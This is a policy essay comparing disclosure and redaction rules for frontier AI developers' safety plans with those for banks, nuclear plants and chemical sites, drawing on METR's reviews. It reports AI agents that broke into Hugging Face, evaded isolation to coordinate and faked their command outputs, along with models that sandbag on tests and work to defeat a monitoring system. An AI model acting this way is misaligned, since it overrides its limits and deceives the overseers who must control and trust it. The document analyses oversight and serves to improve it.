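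Keeping the unredacted text is useful only if somebody can demand it, and the law does not require the developer to send it to anyone. The attorney general, who enforces the law, could presumably obtain it in an investigation, but would need a reason to start one, and the best reason might be in the redacted passage. The public cannot get the text through a public-records request because the state normally has no copy.

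The duty to justify redactions also covers only text that a developer has written and then removed. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A company that writes a vague framework therefore has nothing to redact or justify, while a more candid company may redact more and look more secretive.

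A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation under the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). That is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. It also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but does not penalise weak ones.

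### Risks from models used inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. SB 53 requires the developer's published framework to explain how it assesses the risks of this internal use, but the results go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. The developer sends the office a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

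An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of that provision among the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. In the same round of changes, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

There are decent arguments for keeping the assessments from the public. An assessment could reveal an unreleased model's capabilities to competitors, or weaknesses in the company's monitoring to attackers. These arguments don't explain why the state gets only a summary. Officials at the office read roughly the kind of document that the public reads elsewhere, and the developer keeps the assessment itself.

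Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the California Public Records Act does not apply to them. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report of combined, anonymous information about "critical safety incidents", and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither report has to cover the summaries, so the law does not require anyone to tell the public how many the office received or whether a developer failed to send one. These totals would not help an attacker or a competitor. The backlog in the chemical security programme went unnoticed because no total was published.

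Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These reports are also exempt from public-records requests. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury.

### The European Union's full copy

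The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and further duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that choose not to sign the Code must still meet the duties.

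A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter gives its whole framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also gives the AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk. The developer may redact that report only where national security law requires it.

Under a passage quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a developer must define measurable tiers of risk for each systemic risk it identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. An official with the full report can compare the test results with these tiers, which is a fairly concrete check.

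The Code calls for less publication. Developers publish summarised versions only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company that operates in both places may therefore have to publish material in California that the Code would let it withhold, while European officials read passages that no Californian official has seen.

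Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The power to demand information is probably more useful than the unredacted copy, because officials can ask about things the developer never wrote down. It also applies to companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025.

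Outsiders have little access to what the officials learn. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Anyone may request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access law, but the Commission can refuse to protect a company's commercial interests. The Code does not commit the AI Office to publishing its assessment of a framework, so there is no equivalent of the letters that American bank regulators publish.

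### New York, Illinois and the White House

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have given state officials more access to safety protocols than California's SB 53 did. Developers would have published a redacted protocol and given officials the unredacted text on request, ZwillGen reports. The maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

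The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish an annual report. The department also supervises banks and insurers and is used to reading confidential filings.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, an idea California dropped. The first are due in 2028. An auditor could read every large developer's unredacted documents, including those of companies that have never invited outside review. The public would benefit most if auditors had to report on the redactions as well as on whether the company followed its plan.

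On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor could read only what the company chose to show.

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to the arrangements already in operation, including the Risk Reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes under its own policy.

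| | California: published documents | California: internal-use risks | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the public version? | The developer | Nobody; there is none | The developer | Anthropic |
| Who decides what to withhold? | The developer, on listed grounds | The law keeps everything confidential | The developer, for the public summary | Anthropic |
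| Who reads the whole? | No outsider by right | No outsider by right; state officials get summaries | The AI Office | Reviewers whom Anthropic admits |
| What follows if the plan is bad? | Fines for not publishing or not following it, none for a weak plan | No set consequence | The Commission can demand changes and impose fines | Criticism from reviewers and the public |
| How can an outsider challenge a redaction? | The law provides no route | No route; exempt from public-records requests | A request to the Commission, which it can often refuse | No formal route |

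### What the companies publish

METR compared the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025 on severe risks from their models. Nine companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight included conditions for halting a model's development, and seven committed to testing that would bring out a model's full abilities.

These thresholds are public, unlike the details of the attack that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rates a model "High" in biology if it would give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological threat. Google DeepMind has similar "Critical Capability Levels". Anyone can therefore argue about whether the thresholds are in the right place. The companies withhold some of the evidence about whether a model has reached them.

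OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits it to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a major model, but lets it redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* says the company aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. Under both, the company decides how much of the underlying evidence outsiders can see.

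Anthropic has gone furthest in writing rules for what is withheld. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, it explained that it publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Its Risk Reports come under the voluntary policy. The law's redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes to comply with it, so it probably does not govern redactions in a Risk Report. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has no such limit and should apply to both kinds of document.

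The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and has sections on publication and redactions and on external review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's ordinary shareholder structure that helps choose its board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It must also approve the reviewers, according to the policy's change log. This takes one decision away from management, but it matters only if the Trust uses the power. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

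Anthropic's public reports do contain bad news. The August report revealed that filters meant to stop the models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on about 133 million chats with contractors over about eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) argues that this was the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed an unreleased model that Anthropic has no plans to sell.

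The gap in the filters might not have counted as a critical safety incident under California law unless it had led to harm. The public learned of it from a voluntary document, about four months after the gap closed.

### Five redactions

Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models show most clearly how redaction works in practice, because METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a trial run. They assessed the risk that models such as Claude Opus 4 would act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible.

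Anthropic removed fairly small passages on how it filters training data, how it trains models, how the models differ between generations, and how far some internal research had got. It gave two reasons, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR judged each redaction on four points, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out:

- how much the company had removed, and of what kind
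- whether the stated reason was true
- whether the redaction struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one where it occurred.

Two of the redacted items mattered to METR's own conclusions: an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4, and an account of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but asked it to summarise what was missing. The final report includes a statement that Anthropic had shared this information with METR. This has almost no downside for the company, and although readers still can't see the figure, they know that it exists, what it is evidence for, and that somebody independent has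 looked at it.

In 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, with five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. METR thought that the public safety redaction should also have cited operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside.

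METR nonetheless concluded that publishing any of the five passages in full would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. The labelling mistakes are small, but they show why a stated reason for withholding text needs checking, since only someone who had read the passage could know that it contained no intellectual property.

The label could also matter legally. SB 53 allows a developer to redact trade secrets, but does not mention other commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, its outline for a federal law, would also let developers redact "confidential business information". Under that wording, a company would rarely need to argue about whether a passage was a trade secret.

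A reader cannot tell how much some redactions cover. In the contents list of its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted". The appendix sits between one on the company's security levels and another on how it protects its models from theft, so a reader might guess that it also concerns security. METR's later review covered only the report's section on the danger that AI could automate research, and Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions.

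### What the black bars don't cover

METR objected more to what Anthropic left out of its reports than to what it redacted. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions privately. In one answer, it disclosed that a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than the published result. This made METR slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about undetected faults in other experiments.

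Anthropic also told METR that its automated check for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 percent of its training environments. Anthropic staff had looked over the unchecked environments and found nothing that seemed worse than in the rest, so METR lowered the severity of its complaint. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published these answers, because it had agreed to review redactions and no redaction covered them.

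The most telling case is in the February Risk Report, for which Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Because the model already did so well on most of the relevant tests, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Five initially gave answers implying a substantial chance that the model could do this within three months. After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

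That sentence was inaccurate, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains. Anthropic's private correspondence showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and published one review of the original wording and another that assumed the correction.

METR found other weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50 percent, so employees who put the risk at 0.1 percent and at 40 percent would have given the same answer. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but it did not think Anthropic's published evidence was enough to show this. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without incident.

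A rule like California's, which requires companies to explain redactions, would not have caught the false statement about the report's main piece of evidence, because no redaction was involved. Catching it required someone to ask how the survey had gone and be entitled to an answer.

METR began its review on March 6, 2026, and published the result nine weeks later, on May 8 (METR, 2026). By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

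### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own.

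METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let the investigators read about 1,300 unredacted records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, far more than most outsiders have seen of such an incident.

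OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The two sides agreed that METR could always describe the general scope and terms of its work, and they negotiated wording to mark each redaction. Several are visible:

- METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others in special brackets.
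- Part of the name of the agent that organised much of the cheating is missing, also for intellectual property reasons.
- OpenAI removed some figures related to the length of the records.
- METR left out a few search terms because they named outside companies that nobody had publicly linked to the incident.

According to METR's report, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This assurance is useful but carefully limited, because it covers only what mattered to METR's conclusions on seven questions agreed with OpenAI. The scope excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent another attack, the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards in training, and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not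 vouch for it.

The choice of evidence probably mattered more than the redactions. At first the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 records chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR checked that the new set covered the vast majority of the relevant activity and substantially expanded its findings. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it was free to refuse, and the public would then have read a less complete report with few or no additional redactions.

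METR disclosed that it took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. Air-crash investigators do not have to weigh this risk, because an airline cannot refuse them access.

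The incident may also have fallen under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 records that agents had faked the output of their own commands. Lawyers could argue over whether this met the standard. If OpenAI filed a report with California, nobody can obtain it under the state's public-records law.

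### Who controls the reviewer

Companies have kept some control over almost everything METR has written about their confidential material, on varying terms. METR's published evaluation of GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR listed these omissions in an online reply to a reader's question and wrote that none had affected the conclusions or tone. He thought the arrangement was reasonable for a public evaluation that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

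Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review of the February Risk Report or veto the review's publication, but it did neither. METR was free throughout to say publicly that the review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

METR worked under different terms when it assessed four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the danger that AI agents inside the companies could escape control. A company could drop out without METR announcing it, and METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions. The option to leave quietly may have persuaded some companies to take part, but it also means that readers cannot tell whether another company withdrew,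 perhaps because it disliked the findings. METR reported that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

According to its list of publications, METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on October 20 and the other on November 5. On October 22, it also published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its employees and one from Redwood to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. Details of a weakness that OpenAI had not yet fixed would be among the easiest redactions to defend, since a misbehaving model or an outside attacker could use them directly.

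A reviewer with access to such material also becomes a target. In August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It now holds confidential material from several competing developers, so a single breach could expose more than one of them.

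## Which features of the older regimes would work for AI developers' plans?

Nobody has put an AI developer's plan through the rules for banks, nuclear plants or chemical sites, but an invented plan shows roughly how those rules would divide it. Suppose a developer writes a plan with six items:

1. Protection of model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The plan lists the staff who can reach them and admits that the company might not notice a thief who copied them slowly.
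2. Dangerous-capability tests. In a simulation, the newest model guided untrained people through seven of the ten steps needed to make a pathogen. The plan includes the questions they asked and the model's answers.
3. Thresholds for stopping. The company will halt training if a model gets people through nine steps.
4. A model that acts without authority. The plan describes the warning signs that the company watches for and names the people who can shut the model down. In the last drill, this took them 50 minutes.
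5. AI in safety research. The company expects its current models to do half the work of making the next one safe, and it has no settled way to check what they produce.
6. Competitors. The company believes that two rivals are four months behind, and it would not stop for long unless they stopped too.

AI developers' existing plans include some of the same features. For example, internal safety councils review the response plan when a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

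The table shows where the older regimes would probably put each item. The chemical column combines CFATS, as it worked before 2023, with the Risk Management Program. The placements are inferences, since the officials who wrote these rules were not thinking of AI.

| Item | Large banks | Nuclear plants | Chemical facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | No close category; a general description of information systems is public | Protected | Protected |
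| Test results | Protected, though the regulators' letter names serious faults | National totals public, details protected | Worst-case estimates open to visitors in a reading room |
| Thresholds for stopping | Protected in practice, like trigger levels | The threat is public in general terms, details protected | No category |
| Response to an unauthorised model | Strategy public in outline, steps and timing protected | Protected, as part of the contingency plan | Accident response public, response to an attack protected |
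| AI in safety research | No category | No category | No category |
| Competitors | Protected, among the plan's assumptions | No category | No category |

The nuclear rules suit the protection of weights best. The staff list and the gap in detection would help a thief and are of little use to anyone else. Once the company had closed the gap, officials could disclose it, but only after considering other sites with similar systems. Officials would need to take the same precaution with AI developers, because they share cloud providers, software tools and sources of training data (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*), so several of them could have the same gap.

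The test results are easier to divide. The public summary can include the score of seven steps out of ten, which matters to everyone and from which a would-be poisoner would learn only that the model might be useful. The questions and answers contain the instructions themselves, so they belong in the protected version.

AI developers would probably gain little from keeping their thresholds secret. Banks hide their trigger levels because publishing them could start a run, but AI developers have no depositors, and several already publish their thresholds. Developers may have a reason for secrecy that banks and nuclear plants did not, because a model that had read the plan would know which score to stay below. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised. But a model able to conceal its abilities could probably guess that a high score would have consequences,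 even without knowing the threshold.

Secrecy matters more for the warning signs in item 4, because an intruder or the model itself could avoid them if it knew them. A developer's own AI agents may be able to search its internal files, so "need to know" would have to apply to software as well as staff. There is less reason to keep the 50 minutes secret, because it measures how well the company performs, and the NRC publishes the outcomes of its mock attacks, though only as totals.

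The older rules barely cover the last two items, and neither would help an attacker. The estimate that rivals are four months behind may be commercially sensitive. The company's unwillingness to stop alone should be public, partly because a rival willing to stop on the same terms would otherwise not know this.

### A fixed list of contents

The bank rule's eleven topics required every bank to describe its derivatives and name its important subsidiaries, but each bank defined its core business lines in its own way. Bright and colleagues could therefore use the resulting figures to follow one bank over time, but not to compare banks.

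California already has a list of ten topics for AI developers. The topics, set out in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), cover the first four items of the invented plan at least in part, including weight security and models that get around oversight. The list does not mention the use of AI in safety research or the developer's assumptions about its rivals. Lawmakers could add both without exposing anything useful to an attacker.

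Keeping the terms fixed is harder. Each developer sets its own thresholds, so readers have trouble comparing developers, as they did with banks. They may not be able to follow a single developer over time either. Reviewers for *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained of a "moving goalpost" that had weakened safety frameworks generally.

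It would help if every developer calculated some figures in the same way. Mehta proposes one for outside testing, which multiplies each tester's hours by a score for independence and a score for access, then adds up the results. Publishing this figure would not reveal any test questions. Full access to a model's internals counts as 1, and being able only to send it questions counts as 0.2. Suppose one company reports 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who could only send questions, and another reports 300 hours by equally independent testers with full access. The first scores 200 and the second 300, although the first would look better on hours alone.

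Mehta calls these scores placeholders and expects companies to game any such measure. A developer could pay testers to repeat the same probes, so he would give less credit for duplicated work. Banks gamed the risk weights in their capital rules, and regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own model could lower its capital requirement. An AI regulator would probably have to make similar changes to its rules.

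### Published findings and totals

Bank regulators' letters are informative because the regulators have read every protected plan, can compare the banks, and do not need a bank's permission to publish. METR has read some of the AI companies' protected documents and can compare the companies to some extent, but it needs their agreement to publish.

A government body could meet all three, but the United States has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Days later, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). In Europe, the AI Office reads the full documents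 but has not promised to publish its view of them. Publishing graded letters would require an official reader with permission to write them, but no new technical knowledge.

National totals, the NRC's method, would be a poor way to report how well AI developers protect their models, because they depend on combining results from many firms. They worked badly for the two uranium facilities in the NRC's report. Only about a dozen AI companies have published policies on severe risks, and fewer build the most capable models. If a report gave a total for four of them, each could subtract its own result and learn something about the other three, while the public could not tell which results belonged to which company.

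Figures would work much better for reporting what officials do. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Such figures would have exposed the chemical security programme's backlog without a leak.

### Redactions, and the ban on hiding embarrassment

California requires developers to describe and justify what they remove, which goes further than the rules for living wills. Two features of the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations would strengthen this requirement. The first page of a protected document must name the person who decided it needed protection and give the date. Officials must also stop protecting a document when it no longer meets the test for protection.

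Signed redactions and expiry dates would both suit AI developers' plans. If a named employee had to sign each redaction, a reviewer would know whom to question about it. Expiry dates would be easier to set than for a nuclear plant, where the walls and alarms may stay in place for decades. Much of what a developer hides about a model loses its commercial value once a better model replaces it. Methods of misuse can stay dangerous for longer, because a trick that works on one model often works on the next, so an official would have to check those passages before release.

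Congress's 2009 ban on using a transport-security label to prevent embarrassment would be easy to copy into an AI law but hard to enforce. It took Bayer's internal papers to prove that the company had misused the label. Employees are the most likely source of such evidence at an AI company, so the law would also need to protect them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would give employees who suffered retaliation their jobs back and twice their lost pay, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill would allow redactions on much the same grounds as California does, but the summary mentions no ban on redacting information to prevent embarrassment.

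### Access for critics, and reading rooms

The nuclear rules give an opponent in a licensing case a way to read protected documents, with a presiding officer to settle disputes. The case over fuel storage at Diablo Canyon shows how easily an agency can refuse access. This feature would work for AI developers' plans only if a neutral person could overrule the company, and nobody in AI has that role. AI has no licensing hearing in which a critic could take part, and the reviewers who have read developers' documents did so by invitation.

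A law could create the role, and vetting would be possible, since the nuclear industry already vets contractors. The bigger difficulty is that people who understand a developer's training methods well enough to criticise its plan may well have worked for a competitor, or may later join one. The FDIC employee who stole parts of several living wills was applying for jobs at the banks that wrote them. A reviewer could agree not to join a rival for a fixed period, but that would further shrink a small pool of experts.

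Reading rooms work for chemical plants because neighbours need far fewer estimates than attackers do. This difference does not hold for AI. An engineered disease could put people anywhere at risk, so no local group has a special claim to read a developer's plan, and an attacker might need only one page of it. A reading room open to the general public would therefore inconvenience readers without screening out dangerous ones.

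A reading room might still suit researchers. Approved visitors could read full test reports on paper and take notes but not make copies, which would let more people check a developer's claims than the few METR can send. This would modestly extend what developers have already allowed METR to do, but nobody has tried it.

### Examiners and penalties

Bank regulators have staff to read the plans and can punish banks for bad ones. The closest AI equivalent to the limits they put on Wells Fargo would be to bar a developer from training a larger model until it had fixed its plan. No American law now allows regulators to do this.

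California's SB 53 makes a developer's own commitments binding, as METR's *Frontier AI Regulations* explains, so a company faces the least legal risk if it promises little. In July 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate. In August its own plan for federal law called for the government to hold every developer's published framework to minimum standards (ARI 2026).

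The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act comes closer to this than ARI's July statement suggests. Federally licensed private organisations would judge whether a developer's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and whether the company followed it. They would report to CAISI and to any state attorney general who asked. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The summary leaves open whether a poor verdict would itself be a violation, and it doesn't mention publishing the verdicts. For three years, the bill would also override state laws aimed at AI development, so a weak federal version could leave the public worse off.

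The companies have made proposals too. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 includes an evaluator, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that the evaluator could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if its evaluation ran late. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI sent California proposals for new state rules, according to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic's proposal would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model if independent reviewers confirmed a risk of catastrophe. It would pay the reviewers from a common state-run fund, which would remove one of the pressures METR has described in its own work. OpenAI's proposal would separate a yearly audit of whether a company follows its rules from technical checks of whether its models are safe. It would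 also require developers to build and use emergency shutdown mechanisms.

A third possibility is an industry body. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI but have not agreed on key questions, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Information. The heads of Meta and Nvidia object that such rules would mainly protect the market leaders. Such an authority could supply examiners, but it would depend on the companies it examined for its existence, much as METR now depends on them for access.

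The US government can act faster against AI developers than bank regulators can against banks. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most capable models for 19 days, whereas bank regulators need more than three years to force a sale. But bank regulators publish the standard by which they judge a plan, and the government has published no standard for stopping a model. Developers therefore cannot prepare for the test, and the public cannot tell whether a model passed it.

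### Plans that change within months

The largest banks' plans follow a two-year cycle, while Anthropic had a more capable model before METR had finished reviewing part of one report. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to a few quarters. Copying the banks' calendar would leave regulators judging plans for models developers had already replaced.

The bank rule's definition of a "material change" would serve this purpose better. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this is any event that could foreseeably have a material effect on whether the bank could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way, or on its strategy for doing so. Examples include an important new subsidiary or a new critical operation. For an AI developer, the equivalents might be an internal model far stronger than any public one, or a decision to let AI agents run safety experiments without supervision.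 Under a similar rule, a developer would have to update its plan when something important changed, whatever the date.

California already has part of this. A developer must review its framework every year, and if it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Readers can then see when a threshold changes, but nobody has the power to object. Changes to frameworks need scrutiny because companies weakened important safety commitments as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's October proposal would add a risk report at least every six months, covering internal models that are substantially more capable than the public versions.

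Whether a plan covers a whole company or a single model matters as much as its timetable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for regulating a developer as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders, instead of regulating each model separately. A plan for the company should last longer than a plan for a model. For example, the list of people who can order a shutdown probably changes less often than the model itself.

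### A failure that nobody has seen

Bank regulators could write a useful list of requirements because they had seen what went wrong at Lehman Brothers. Chemical engineers can calculate how far a cloud of gas will drift. AI developers have had serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but no catastrophe to work backwards from, so regulators could easily require a thorough account of the wrong dangers.

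The NRC's mock attacks are the most promising model, because they test whether people can respond and do not depend on predicting the exact attack. AI companies already do something similar in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, power or telecommunications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios. OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises. A regulator could require one a year, help to design it, and publish whether each company's staff contained the model and how long they took. Publishing only combined results would be less useful and, with so few companies, would conceal little about each one. The regulator could withhold a bad result until the company had fixed the fault.

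Regulators can also learn from incident reports what failure looks like. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research, and proposes mandatory reporting after a model's release. The July 2026 break-in happened during testing, so a regime that began at release would not have covered it.

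### Rivals and foreign states

The banks' argument about competition is stronger for AI developers. A rival could use a stolen training method immediately, but a stolen list of the businesses JPMorganChase would sell if it were in serious trouble would be useful only then. Foreign governments would also want the training method. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats model weights and research ideas as the core secrets of AI and considers it implausible that companies could protect them from the most capable states. It aims instead for security that would stop terrorists and disloyal insiders.

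A single government store of every leading developer's protected plan would attract the best intelligence services in the world, and the incidents at the FDIC and CISA show that agencies also lose control of such stores for more ordinary reasons. Examiners could instead read the most sensitive pages on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, and keep only their findings. The company could later change the text, so the regulator could keep a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. This arrangement is an inference from the leaks, and none of the older regimes used it.

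### Proposals to copy the older regimes

#### Living wills for models

Mehta borrows most directly from banking. His paper matches six features of bank regulation with equivalents for AI, and turns the living will into a plan for retiring a dangerous model or shutting it down in an emergency. The plan is meant to uncover hidden dependencies before a crisis. In the June shutdown that De Mooy describes, customers discovered without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they relied on. A hospital, for example, would learn from a shutdown plan how much notice it would get and what it could use instead.

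He also sets out the limits of the comparison. Nobody can audit an AI model's abilities as an accountant audits a balance sheet. Investors do not constantly reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank could step in after a dangerous model had spread. He takes seriously the criticism that the bank-style measures could look rigorous without being so and give "false assurance", and suggests treating them as experiments and testing them in exercises. He warns that officials could use the reports to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour, and suggests limiting how officials may use the information and setting an expiry date for the scheme.

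His version of the living will looks sound if its scope stays narrow. A plan for switching off one model has a clear test, which is to switch it off in a drill and see what breaks. Such a plan could not cover everything, because a developer that has publicly released a model's weights cannot shut down the copies other people run.

A literal living will, for a developer's bankruptcy, would be harder to write. In 2025 Mint's *Is OpenAI becoming too big to fail?* compared OpenAI's many deals with its suppliers and investors to the ties between banks before 2008. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that a developer's models may depend on licensed data and other firms' computers, which makes it difficult to establish what the bankrupt company owns. For safety, any developer's plan could usefully include a paragraph on who would guard the weights while a court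 decides who owns them.

#### A protected category for AI security

Several writers have drawn on nuclear secrecy. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites nuclear plants' filed security plans as a precedent for checking AI developers' security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies report their protections to the government under rules that become stricter as models improve. *Superintelligence Strategy* also includes research ideas among the secrets that need guarding.

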